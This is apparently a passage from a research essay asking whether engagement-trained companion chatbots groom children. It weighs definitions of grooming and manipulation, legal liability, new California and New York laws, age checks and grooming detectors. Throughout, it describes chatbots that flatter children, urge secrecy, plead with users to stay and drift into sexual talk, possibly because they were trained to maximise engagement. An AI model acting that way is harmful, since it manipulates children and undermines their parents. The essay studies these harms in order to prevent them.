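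To test whether engagement training causes grooming-like behavior, researchers could compare one model before and after that training. They would give both versions the same characters, some possessive and some friendly, and have adult testers play children from fixed scripts. The child would praise her parents in half the scripts and complain about them in the other half, and she would raise romance in only some. If the trained version criticized parents more often even to children who praised them, sycophancy and following the child's lead could not explain the difference. If both versions behaved alike, fiction or the characters' descriptions would be more likely causes of any grooming-like behavior.

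The scripts would have to cover several weeks of simulated time, with the chatbot's memory on, to show whether early trust changed what came later. Chai has compared chatbots with and without an engagement signal, and Meta has done the same with heart reactions, so both companies have had the models needed for a first version of this test.

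## Can there be grooming when nobody intends it?

Suppose an experiment showed that engagement training had taught a chatbot to win children's trust, encourage secrets and gradually lead them into sexual talk, although nobody at the company wanted this. Most researchers' definitions would not count this as grooming, because they treat sexual abuse as the groomer's goal. Some philosophers argue that a machine can manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. Their arguments are fairly convincing, but grooming is a narrower idea than manipulation, and the evidence doesn't yet support applying the word to such a chatbot.

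### The case for requiring an aim

Researchers have usually described grooming as something a person does on purpose. Kaya and Erdem write that the field has historically treated it as deliberate and strategic. Dolev-Cohen and colleagues write that it typically involves an intention to exploit the child sexually. Winters and colleagues criticize several older definitions for not naming child sexual abuse as the intended outcome. They want the definition to include that intended outcome even though the abuse may never happen.

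However, these definitions don't require a conscious plan. An offender's behavior can be aimed at sexual contact even if the offender wouldn't admit it.

If grooming does not require conscious thought, the definition might narrowly cover machines. Elliott's model of grooming draws on the study of thermostats, which adjust toward a target without wanting anything. A chatbot could in principle run the same loop of checking a child's response and adjusting to it, but toward a different target. The offender in Elliott's model builds rapport and guards against discovery in order to reach sexual contact. A chatbot trained for engagement would do these things, if it did them at all, to keep the child typing.

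The aim also separates groomers from kind adults, who may do much the same things in the first weeks. A definition that omits the aim needs another way to distinguish them.

Grooming need not aim at the groomer's own sexual pleasure. *Child sexual exploitation and abuse*, citing a review of 74 studies, reports that research consistently identifies the offender's sexual gratification as a primary motive for exploitation. But a trafficker who wins a girl's trust in order to sell her to other people may want only money. Most people would call this grooming, because the trafficker intends other people to use her sexually. A purely commercial motive therefore doesn't rule out grooming by a companion chatbot company. It matters more whether anyone at the company intends children to have sexual conversations with its chatbots.

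### Function without intention

Another approach starts from what happens to the child. In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, the law professor Yvonne McDermott Rees argues that some chatbots have repeatedly drawn users, including minors, into unwanted sexual messages, and that a human who did this would be committing grooming, sexual harassment or both. Extending this argument leads to a functional view, on which any pattern that reliably has the effects of grooming is grooming, whatever produced it.

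A lot depends on what "function" means. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a more careful definition would count a behavior as grooming only if it exists because it makes sexual abuse easier. If every effect counted as a function, the definition would include people who haven't groomed anyone, such as a kind coach who may leave a boy more trusting of adults, which could make it easier for a different man to abuse him later.

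Philosophers have developed this kind of account for manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarizes "Manipulative Machines", a paper by Pepp and colleagues, for general readers. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend interesting videos and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm learns to show people extremist propaganda, which holds the attention of viewers who hate it as well as those who like it. The engineer never tried to manipulate anyone, but the viewers still seem to have been manipulated.

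But simply dropping the requirement of intention would make too many things count as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues also imagine Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger who looks like an ex-partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's face affects Daniel without engaging his judgment, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The behavior must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must be part of the reason the behavior exists. The stranger fails the second condition because Daniel's reaction has nothing to do with why the stranger looks that way, whereas viewers' reactions help explain why the algorithm shows propaganda.

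In the farewell study, the chatbots' pleas for users to stay could meet both conditions, since they got people who had wanted to leave to keep typing. If a company's training favored such pleas because they work, the chatbot is manipulative even if no employee read one. But if the model only copied them from love stories, the pleas fail the second condition, so the same messages to a child could be manipulative from one chatbot and not from another.

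That result is awkward for anyone who cares mainly about the child. The distinction is still useful in practice, because removing the engagement signal could fix one chatbot but would not help the other.

### Manipulation as carelessness

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether the method reveals any reason to do so. For example, a meditation app's reminder is manipulative if its designers chose it only to increase engagement, but not if they chose it because it shows users why they might want to meditate. Under this definition, a manipulator must have an aim but need not want to deceive or harm anyone.

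In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) allows the aim behind manipulation to be the function of a feature, such as a button that offers the next video. In one example, a website owner lets software test several designs and automatically install the most effective one. If that design tricks customers, the owner has manipulated them by being indifferent to how it works. A companion chatbot company that releases whichever version keeps users longest, without asking why, is in a similar position. Klenk treated tuning generative AI for influence as a future possibility, but in 2023 Chai had already published its method of choosing replies by engagement.

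Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its purpose had been to show the user what she has reason to do. If a girl with an exam in the morning says she is going to bed, a chatbot with that purpose would say good night. A riddle chosen to keep her awake would be a sign of indifference.

One objection to Klenk's definition is that it covers too much. It counts many ordinary sales as manipulation, as well as parents coaxing a small child without explaining why. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That reply doesn't work for grooming, because nobody would accept a definition on which some grooming of children is fine. Klenk also concedes that generative AI might be inherently manipulative, in which case the label would be useless for telling good products from bad ones.

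### Can a chatbot have an aim of its own?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are less confident that intent can be left out. They discuss four possible ingredients of manipulation by AI:

- incentive, meaning that influencing the person would raise the system's reward in training
- intent
- covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of the attempt to influence them
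- harm

A definition that doesn't require intent may count accidents, such as a harmful reply that a model produces once while trying out replies in training. Requiring intent means someone has to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on how. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves an objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for its safety.

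One test for intent is to change what an action leads to and see whether the system adapts. Researchers could train one copy of a companion with simulated children who stay longer when they keep secrets, and another with simulated children whose parents become suspicious and step in sooner. If only the first copy encouraged secrecy, its behavior would depend on what secrecy achieves. This would be good evidence that the chatbot pursued engagement, but no evidence that it pursued sexual abuse.

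Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, while Klenk points out that a guilt trip can be obvious to its victim and still work. Klenk seems to be right about companion chatbots, since a teenager may know that a character's loneliness is invented and still feel too guilty to leave.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

The table applies three possible definitions of grooming to four invented cases.

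| Case | Someone must aim at sexual abuse | Grooming's effects are enough | The behavior must exist because it makes sexual abuse easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coach befriends a lonely boy and wants nothing from him | No | Yes, if this makes him easier for someone else to abuse | No |
| An author writes a character to seduce children | Yes | Yes, if it succeeds | Yes |
| A model learns from engagement data to flatter children and encourage secrets | No | Yes, if this leads to sexual talk | Only if training favored these habits because they led to sexual talk |
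| A model copies a seduction from romantic fiction | No | Yes, if a child is drawn in | No |

A definition based on effects alone gives the wrong answer about the coach, which is a good reason to reject it. The other two definitions differ only on the model trained for engagement, so the choice between them depends on that case.

Someone who writes a chatbot character with a sexual aim is the easiest case in theory, but that aim is hard to establish. Most people who write seductive characters probably want a good story or a fantasy for adults, and may never learn that a child used the character. But a person can pursue an aim through a chatbot. McDermott Rees describes a Massachusetts man, James Florence, who gave chatbots a woman's personal details and had them impersonate her in sexual conversations. One would invite users to her home if they asked where she lived. The chatbots generated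 the messages, but Florence was convicted of cyberstalking. Someone who built a character to accustom children to sexual talk would likewise be grooming them through a chatbot.

In an engagement-trained model, flattery and secrecy function to keep a child on the app. In grooming, they serve to make sexual abuse possible and hide it. The two functions would overlap if sexual talk kept children typing and training reinforced flattery because it led to sexual talk. The child's sexual exploitation would then help explain the flattery, as it does with the trafficker who wants only money. That would deserve to be called grooming, even if no human intended it.

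Nobody has shown that any companion chatbot has developed in this way, and training that looks only a few messages ahead is unlikely to cause this, for the reasons given earlier. Without such evidence, it is more accurate to say that a manipulative product engaged a child in sexual talk, and that the result resembled grooming.

This narrow use of the word has a drawback. Klenk notes that people can choose a concept partly for the consequences of using it, and Winters and colleagues hope that a clear definition of grooming will help therapists reduce victims' self-blame. A 13-year-old who is ashamed of what she typed to a chatbot might be relieved to learn that the conversation followed a known pattern of manipulation. But calling it grooming might also lead her to believe that an adult had picked her out, and Winters and colleagues cite another researcher's warning against making the term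 a catch-all. A therapist can explain the resemblance to grooming without telling the girl that someone groomed her.

We can also hold chatbots to a high standard whether or not we call their behavior grooming. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people.

### Where human intent may still lie

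Even if a chatbot has no sexual aim, the people responsible for it may have known what it was doing. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI, including the aims of its designers, the purpose of the product, the aims of its user and foreseeable harm. The last is a substitute for intent, as in negligence, where a person is at fault for failing to take care.

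A company's involvement can range from intent to negligence. If managers want children to have sexual conversations because those children stay longer, their aim is close to the trafficker's. If they know about the conversations and change nothing, they have accepted the harm, even if they don't want the conversations. If they never checked, they may only be negligent.

Meta's internal guidelines, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, are the best-known evidence of what people at a company were willing to allow. On August 25, the attorneys general of 44 states and territories wrote to Meta and other AI companies, including Character Technologies and Chai. They stated that Meta had approved assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They wrote that this appeared to break their criminal laws,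 and that using a machine does not excuse conduct that would be unlawful for a human.

The letter calls the products "predatory" but doesn't use the word "grooming". Jonathan Skrmetti, the Tennessee attorney general who led the group, made that charge in his office's press release, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). He contrasted an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, with people who adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming."

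Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was authentic. It said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them.

Skrmetti was right to treat written permission differently from a malfunction, because a guideline, unlike a chat log, shows what staff were prepared to accept. But the quoted passage doesn't show that anyone at Meta wanted its assistants to flirt with children, or approved flirting as preparation for sexual abuse. It also concerns a kind of conversation, not a process in which trust and secrecy lead to something further. Meta could accurately be accused of authorizing romantic talk with children, which is a very serious charge.

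The charge of grooming would be much stronger if Meta's staff had known that such talk kept children coming back and had approved it for that reason. The attorneys general don't allege this in their letter, but they note that the companies have immediate access to data on how people use their products, and they warn that any company that "knowingly" harms children will answer for it. A company that receives repeated evidence of sexual talk with minors can't claim for long that it didn't know.

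### Other names for the same behavior

*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, proposes the term "chatbot-driven" for abuse that the chatbot starts without particular prompting from the user. Examples include unwanted sexual messages and coercive, controlling or grooming behavior. McGlynn and colleagues chose "driven" because it is more neutral than "perpetrator" and describes the act without saying who is responsible.

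They distinguish this from "chatbot-enabled" abuse, in which a person uses a chatbot to help stalk someone or groom a child, and "chatbot-simulated" abuse, in which the user and the chatbot write an abusive scene together. The distinction is useful because "AI grooming" could mean either a chatbot that behaves like a groomer or one that advises a groomer.

The categories are harder to apply to the lawsuits, where it is often unclear who started the sexual talk. In Sewell Setzer's published exchange, both sides escalated, so it seems partly chatbot-driven and partly simulated. McGlynn and colleagues accept that their types overlap. They are less consistent about neutrality, because their definition still calls the chatbot a "perpetrator". They also say that designers may not have wholly envisaged chatbot-driven abuse, yet describe it as the result of deliberate design. Their framework concerns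 women and girls, but Sewell, J.F. and the 13-year-old in the British account were boys.

Sexual harassment and coercive control are more familiar labels that avoid the question of a sexual aim. Sexual harassment fits the cases of the Replika reviewers who received advances after saying no, and of Juliana Peralta and J.F., who allegedly objected. It fits less well when a child welcomed the messages, which is what a groomer tries to bring about. Coercive control usually describes someone who dominates a partner through isolation, surveillance and threats. A character that demands loyalty or forbids the user to leave looks similar, even without sexual content, but it has no power over the child outside the chat.

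The term "defective design" can cover all of this behavior and directs attention to the company. But it would describe a faulty brake equally well, and it leaves out the distinctive feature of these cases, that a child came to trust a character and then received sexual messages from it or from others like it.

### How the law assigns responsibility without intent

Criminal law on grooming generally assumes a human offender. Many of the child sex offenses in England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 apply to "a person aged 18 or over", which a chatbot is not. The offense of sexual communication with a child also requires the offender to communicate intentionally and for the purpose of sexual gratification. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to use it against managers who wanted only engagement, even if they knew what the chatbot was writing.

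McGlynn and colleagues propose a new offense of dangerous deployment to fill such gaps. It would apply to a company or person that releases a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They compare it to dangerous driving, where a prosecutor doesn't have to prove the driver wanted to hurt anyone. AI companies tend to answer that users misuse their products. McDermott Rees replies that much of the abuse comes from how companies build their chatbots and what they optimize them to do.

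Laws against the same conduct can differ on whether it must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts treat proof of it as important evidence. Internal guidelines and emails could therefore matter even in a case that doesn't formally require proof of intent.

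Most of the families have brought product liability claims, which do not require proof of intent. A plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026) summarizes a proposal by the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero to apply this law to AI companions. Features that encourage addiction could count as design defects, and a company could also be liable for failing to warn users about emotional harm. Courts would first have to accept that software is a product, which the defendants in Garcia's case disputed.

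These claims are still difficult to prove. The family would have to show that the chatbot's design caused the harm, but a depressed teenager may already have been unwell before using the app. In many American states, the family would also have to show that a safer design was feasible. The farewell study could help them show this, because Flourish always let users leave.

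## How could the pattern be prevented?

Each possible cause of grooming-like behavior calls for a different remedy. A company can change what it rewards a model for, review its characters, train the model to decline sexual role-play with children, or remove features that draw children back to the chatbot. The evidence is strongest for changing the reward, which experiments show changes what a model writes. Age limits and new laws get more attention, but very little evidence yet shows how well they protect children.

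### Changing the reward

If engagement training causes the behavior, a company can reward something else. When Meta rewarded its assistant for heart reactions, it said goodbye more often but also became less helpful. Simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that filtering bad conversations out of the training data is less reliable.

A company could also test each new version before release by running scripted chats in which a supposed child says good night, refuses a sexual advance or mentions that her mother is asking about the app. It would then hold back any version that handled these chats worse than the last one did, no matter how many users it kept. A new California law, called Adam's Law after the teenager in the Raine case, will require companies from July 2027 to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to act to reduce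 them (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Each company chooses its own tests, however. Outside audits start by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from them until 2032. That exemption probably covers most firms that sell only companion chatbots.

Another clause, which may affect training more directly, allows a company to use personal information from a child's chats only where this is necessary to provide the service, keep it safe or obey the law. Training a reward model on those chats to make conversations longer arguably serves none of these purposes, although a company could reply that training is part of maintaining the product.

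In *JAMA Pediatrics*, Radesky and colleagues propose a stricter principle, that a chatbot's rapport with a young user should always serve a specific goal, such as effective tutoring, and never build attachment for its own sake. A tutoring chatbot could encourage a girl who is stuck on fractions, because encouragement helps her keep trying, but it couldn't tell her that it had missed her. The principle is harder to apply to a companion chatbot. If keeping someone company counts as a specific goal, the principle rules out very little, and if it doesn't, the principle rules out companion chatbots for minors altogether. The proposal is based on developmental research, not on a trial of chatbots built this way. Meta may provide a partial test, since it plans special characters for teenagers that stick to topics like education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

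### Reviewing characters and fiction

If a chatbot acts like a possessive boyfriend because its creator described it that way, the company can block children from using that character. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a test in which accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could not open certain Character.AI characters, while an adult account could. Instagram's block was broader. In a test described in 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*, accounts with a minor's birth date could not open the section for user-made characters. In both tests, the blocks worked for users who gave a child's age.

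A reviewer has to check what a character writes as well as its description, because characters don't always follow their descriptions. The check should preferably cover messages from an hour into a chat as well as the first few lines. Software would have to do most of this checking, because Character.AI has more than 10 million characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the platform's young users.

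Removing romantic fiction from the training text would address behavior that isn't in any character's description, but it could make a chatbot as bland as Chai's was before the company added novels to its training text. A more practical rule might separate the story from the child's life. For example, a character in a spy plot could swear the child to secrecy about the stolen plans, but it could never suggest hiding anything from her real mother.

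### When the child leads

Many children write sexual role-play themselves, so a safe chatbot has to decline it as well as avoid starting it. Radesky and colleagues want no sexual or sensual content in products that minors use. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, has a narrower rule. It requires companies to prevent sexually explicit material, tell minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take breaks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers.

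A ban on explicit material takes effect late in the process. In Olivia's chat with the art teacher, Character.AI's filter activated only after the secrecy and the romantic confession. Adam's Law would apply earlier, because it requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, but its own rules on chatbot behavior don't start until July 1, 2027. The deletion has no separate start date, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the state may have neither set of rules for the first half of 2027 unless another law applies.

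A bare refusal could leave a child ashamed of having asked. A better reply would end the scene without blaming her, offer a different story, and suggest she talk to an adult or contact a helpline if she seems to be describing something that happened to her. Adam's Law expressly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse. A chatbot needs similar care when a teenager complains about his parents. It can take his anger seriously without agreeing that they are cruel.

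### Memory, notifications and time limits

Some remedies work whatever the model has learned. For children, Adam's Law turns off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so they protect children even if their parents have never heard of the app. This is an advantage over controls that parents must switch on. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found that posts in Reddit forums for parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as those in forums for teenagers. Controls that parents switch on can also fail, as J.F.'s parents allege theirs did.

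Memory matters most for the comparison with grooming, because a character can bring up last week's secret as proof of a special bond only if it remembers the secret. New York's new law forbids a chatbot to use personal details that a minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This would make it much harder for a chatbot to build on a minor's trust from one month to the next. But the clause also covers details about health and well-being and has no safety exception, so a chatbot might have to ignore that a girl wrote yesterday about hurting herself. California's rule is better because it exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

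### What the two new laws forbid

California's governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, and New York's governor signed that state's law on October 28. The table compares the two laws' rules for minors, using the text in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) and GovBuddy's copy of the California law.

| Behavior | New York, from January 1, 2027 | California, from July 1, 2027 |
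|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Bans flattery and sycophancy | Covers praise out of proportion to the context |
| Special relationship | Bans claiming any personal relationship | Covers simulated romance and claims of a unique bond |
| Secrecy | Bans encouraging secrecy about the chats | Covers encouraging a child to hide use or evade parental controls |
| Isolation | Bans encouraging a child to self-isolate or not to seek help | Covers discouraging a child from telling adults about health or safety concerns |
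| Pleas to stay | Bans emotional appeals | Covers discouraging breaks and urging frequent returns |
| Sexual content | Bans sexually explicit content | Covers obscene and sexual abuse material |

New York bans these behaviors outright, while California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent them. Together, the rules cover most of the grooming checklist, and neither state requires proof that a chatbot or its maker intended abuse. New York's law applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants.

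The weakness of New York's law is its breadth. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, objected on behalf of a technology trade group that vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and wanted the bill to cover only children under 13. Trade groups usually oppose regulation of their members, but this objection has some force, because a tutor that praises a mediocre essay could break the rule on flattery. The rule on secrecy is much clearer, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a chatbot to ask a child to hide their conversations.

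California's law met less resistance from the industry. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

Neither law's rules on chatbot behavior have taken effect, so there are no results to judge. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS. JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and voluntary promises did little to make social media safer. It also advises lawmakers to review each law's effects after passing it. For these two laws, a reviewer could repeat the farewell study on minors' accounts before and after the rules start.

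### Keeping children out

Companies can protect children from the pattern without knowing its cause by keeping them off companion chatbots. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, limit those chats to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Meta paused access to its AI characters for teenagers and for users who say they are adults but whom its software flags as likely teenagers (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). Teenagers can still use the Meta AI assistant, so the pause doesn't stop them from having social conversations with a chatbot.

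Such bans depend on the age check. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about Character.AI's plans within a day of the announcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* also describes signing up with a false age as easy, though its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. The keyboard study by Maheux and colleagues recorded what children typed until September 2025, two months before the ban. The same records for 2026, if available, would show how many children stopped using Character.AI and how many went elsewhere.

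Australia also relies heavily on age checks and content filters. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, call these "locks and blocks" and compare Australia's online safety code with earlier American laws and OpenAI's own policies. They rate Australia as strong on blocking and on holding companies accountable, but think its code should do more about unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots. OpenAI's policies are nearly the opposite, with good rules about relationships but little outside accountability. Fraser and colleagues want a general duty of care, which would make companies responsible for risks that no lawmaker had listed. They compared the wording of the rules and did not study how the rules affect children.

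### What carries over from grooming prevention

Schools and parents already teach children how to respond to groomers, and some of those lessons also work for chatbots. In *From Vulnerable to Resilient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote old decoy transcripts in modern slang and showed ten scenes to 51 parents and 23 teenagers. For each scene, participants wrote one reply they thought would put a teenager at risk and one they thought would be safe. The safe replies set boundaries, declined directly, showed awareness of the risk or avoided the conversation. The study didn't test whether these replies would protect a child.

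Of the advice children get about grooming, the advice about secrecy transfers best to chatbots. A child can learn that if a person or a chatbot asks her to hide a conversation from her parents, she has a reason to tell them. She can apply this without working out who is writing or why. The lesson should also cover secrets that were the child's own idea. Parents can help by not automatically taking the app away when she tells them.

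Other replies may work less well on a chatbot. A warning that the request is illegal may scare off a stranger, but it won't deter a chatbot. A chatbot sometimes continues the scene after a child refuses, so children also need to know how to close the app, block its notifications and delete the account.

Advising teenagers to look for a stranger's hidden motive could even mislead them. Zhang and colleagues criticize the "stranger danger" myth, the idea that predators look obviously suspicious, because most unwanted approaches come from people who seem harmless or whom the teenager already knows. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because a girl who asks what it wants from her may correctly answer "nothing" and conclude that she is safe. She would learn more by asking whether it accepts a refusal, whether it lets her leave, and whether she sees less of her friends since she started using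 it.

### Why grooming detectors may misfire

Software that flags grooming in human chats could also be used to monitor chatbots, but it has a history of false alarms. In *Not Everything Is Online Grooming*, Prosser and Edwards (2024) gave six language models eight excerpts from real conversations, some between adults and some between minors, none of which was grooming. Each model answered eight questions about each excerpt ten times, for 3,840 answers in all.

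All six models sometimes found risks that weren't there, and did so more often when the question mentioned grooming. Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber's music as a sign that she sought male approval. Some models mistook adults for minors even though the question gave their ages, and others made up quotes. Those models are long out of date, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But early grooming is still hard to identify because it looks like friendship.

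Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when grooming is rare. To use invented figures, suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains grooming, and a tool catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

Chatbots add both missed cases and false alarms. A detector trained on offenders' messages may look for plans to meet or questions about where the child's parents are. It could miss a chatbot that does neither but keeps criticizing the parents. It could also flag every forbidden romance, including one that an adult user is enjoying.

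Monitoring a chatbot is easier in one respect, though, because a false alarm can't get an innocent person labeled an offender, as it can in a chat between people. If the filter flags a chatbot's draft reply, the company can simply send a different one. It can therefore set the filter to flag even borderline replies, as long as it doesn't report every alarm to the child's parents. A filter that checks one reply at a time would still miss gradual escalation, so the company would also need to check the conversation as a whole.

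### What prevention costs

A ban would deprive some teenagers of something they value. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts describe companions as a source of comfort and a place to explore identity or rehearse difficult conversations, but also as a cause of dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent grief or guilt. People who post about companions probably care about them more than the average user does, so we can't tell from the posts how many teenagers a ban would hurt.

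How a company ends access also matters. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users react when companions change or disappear, counts Character.AI's ban on minors as a disruption. A company could soften the loss by giving notice, letting teenagers keep a copy of their chats, and telling them where to find human support. Radesky and colleagues advise doctors to help teenagers who seek AI companionship find offline activities that match their interests, and to refer those who use chatbots for mental health support to counseling.

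Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children. New York doesn't let companies simply take a user's word that they are an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must delete the data afterwards. In California, a company can skip the age check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. This option suits a homework helper much better than an app that sells romance to adults.

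Strict rules on one app may also push users to another with looser rules. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that after platforms such as Character.AI and Replika tightened their limits on role-play, unhappy users often recommended alternatives with looser moderation. Some left a platform but continued to pursue AI romance. The study isn't specific to teenagers, but they can read the same recommendations. They also have many apps to choose from, since the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures cited by Rauh and colleagues.

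Rules that cover every app reduce this problem. Under a separate California law, apps must ask the phone's operating system or the app store for the user's age bracket, so a child can't simply give each new app a false birth date. But children can still reach chatbots through websites. When SpicyChat's iPhone app disappeared from Apple's store, its users had to move to the website.
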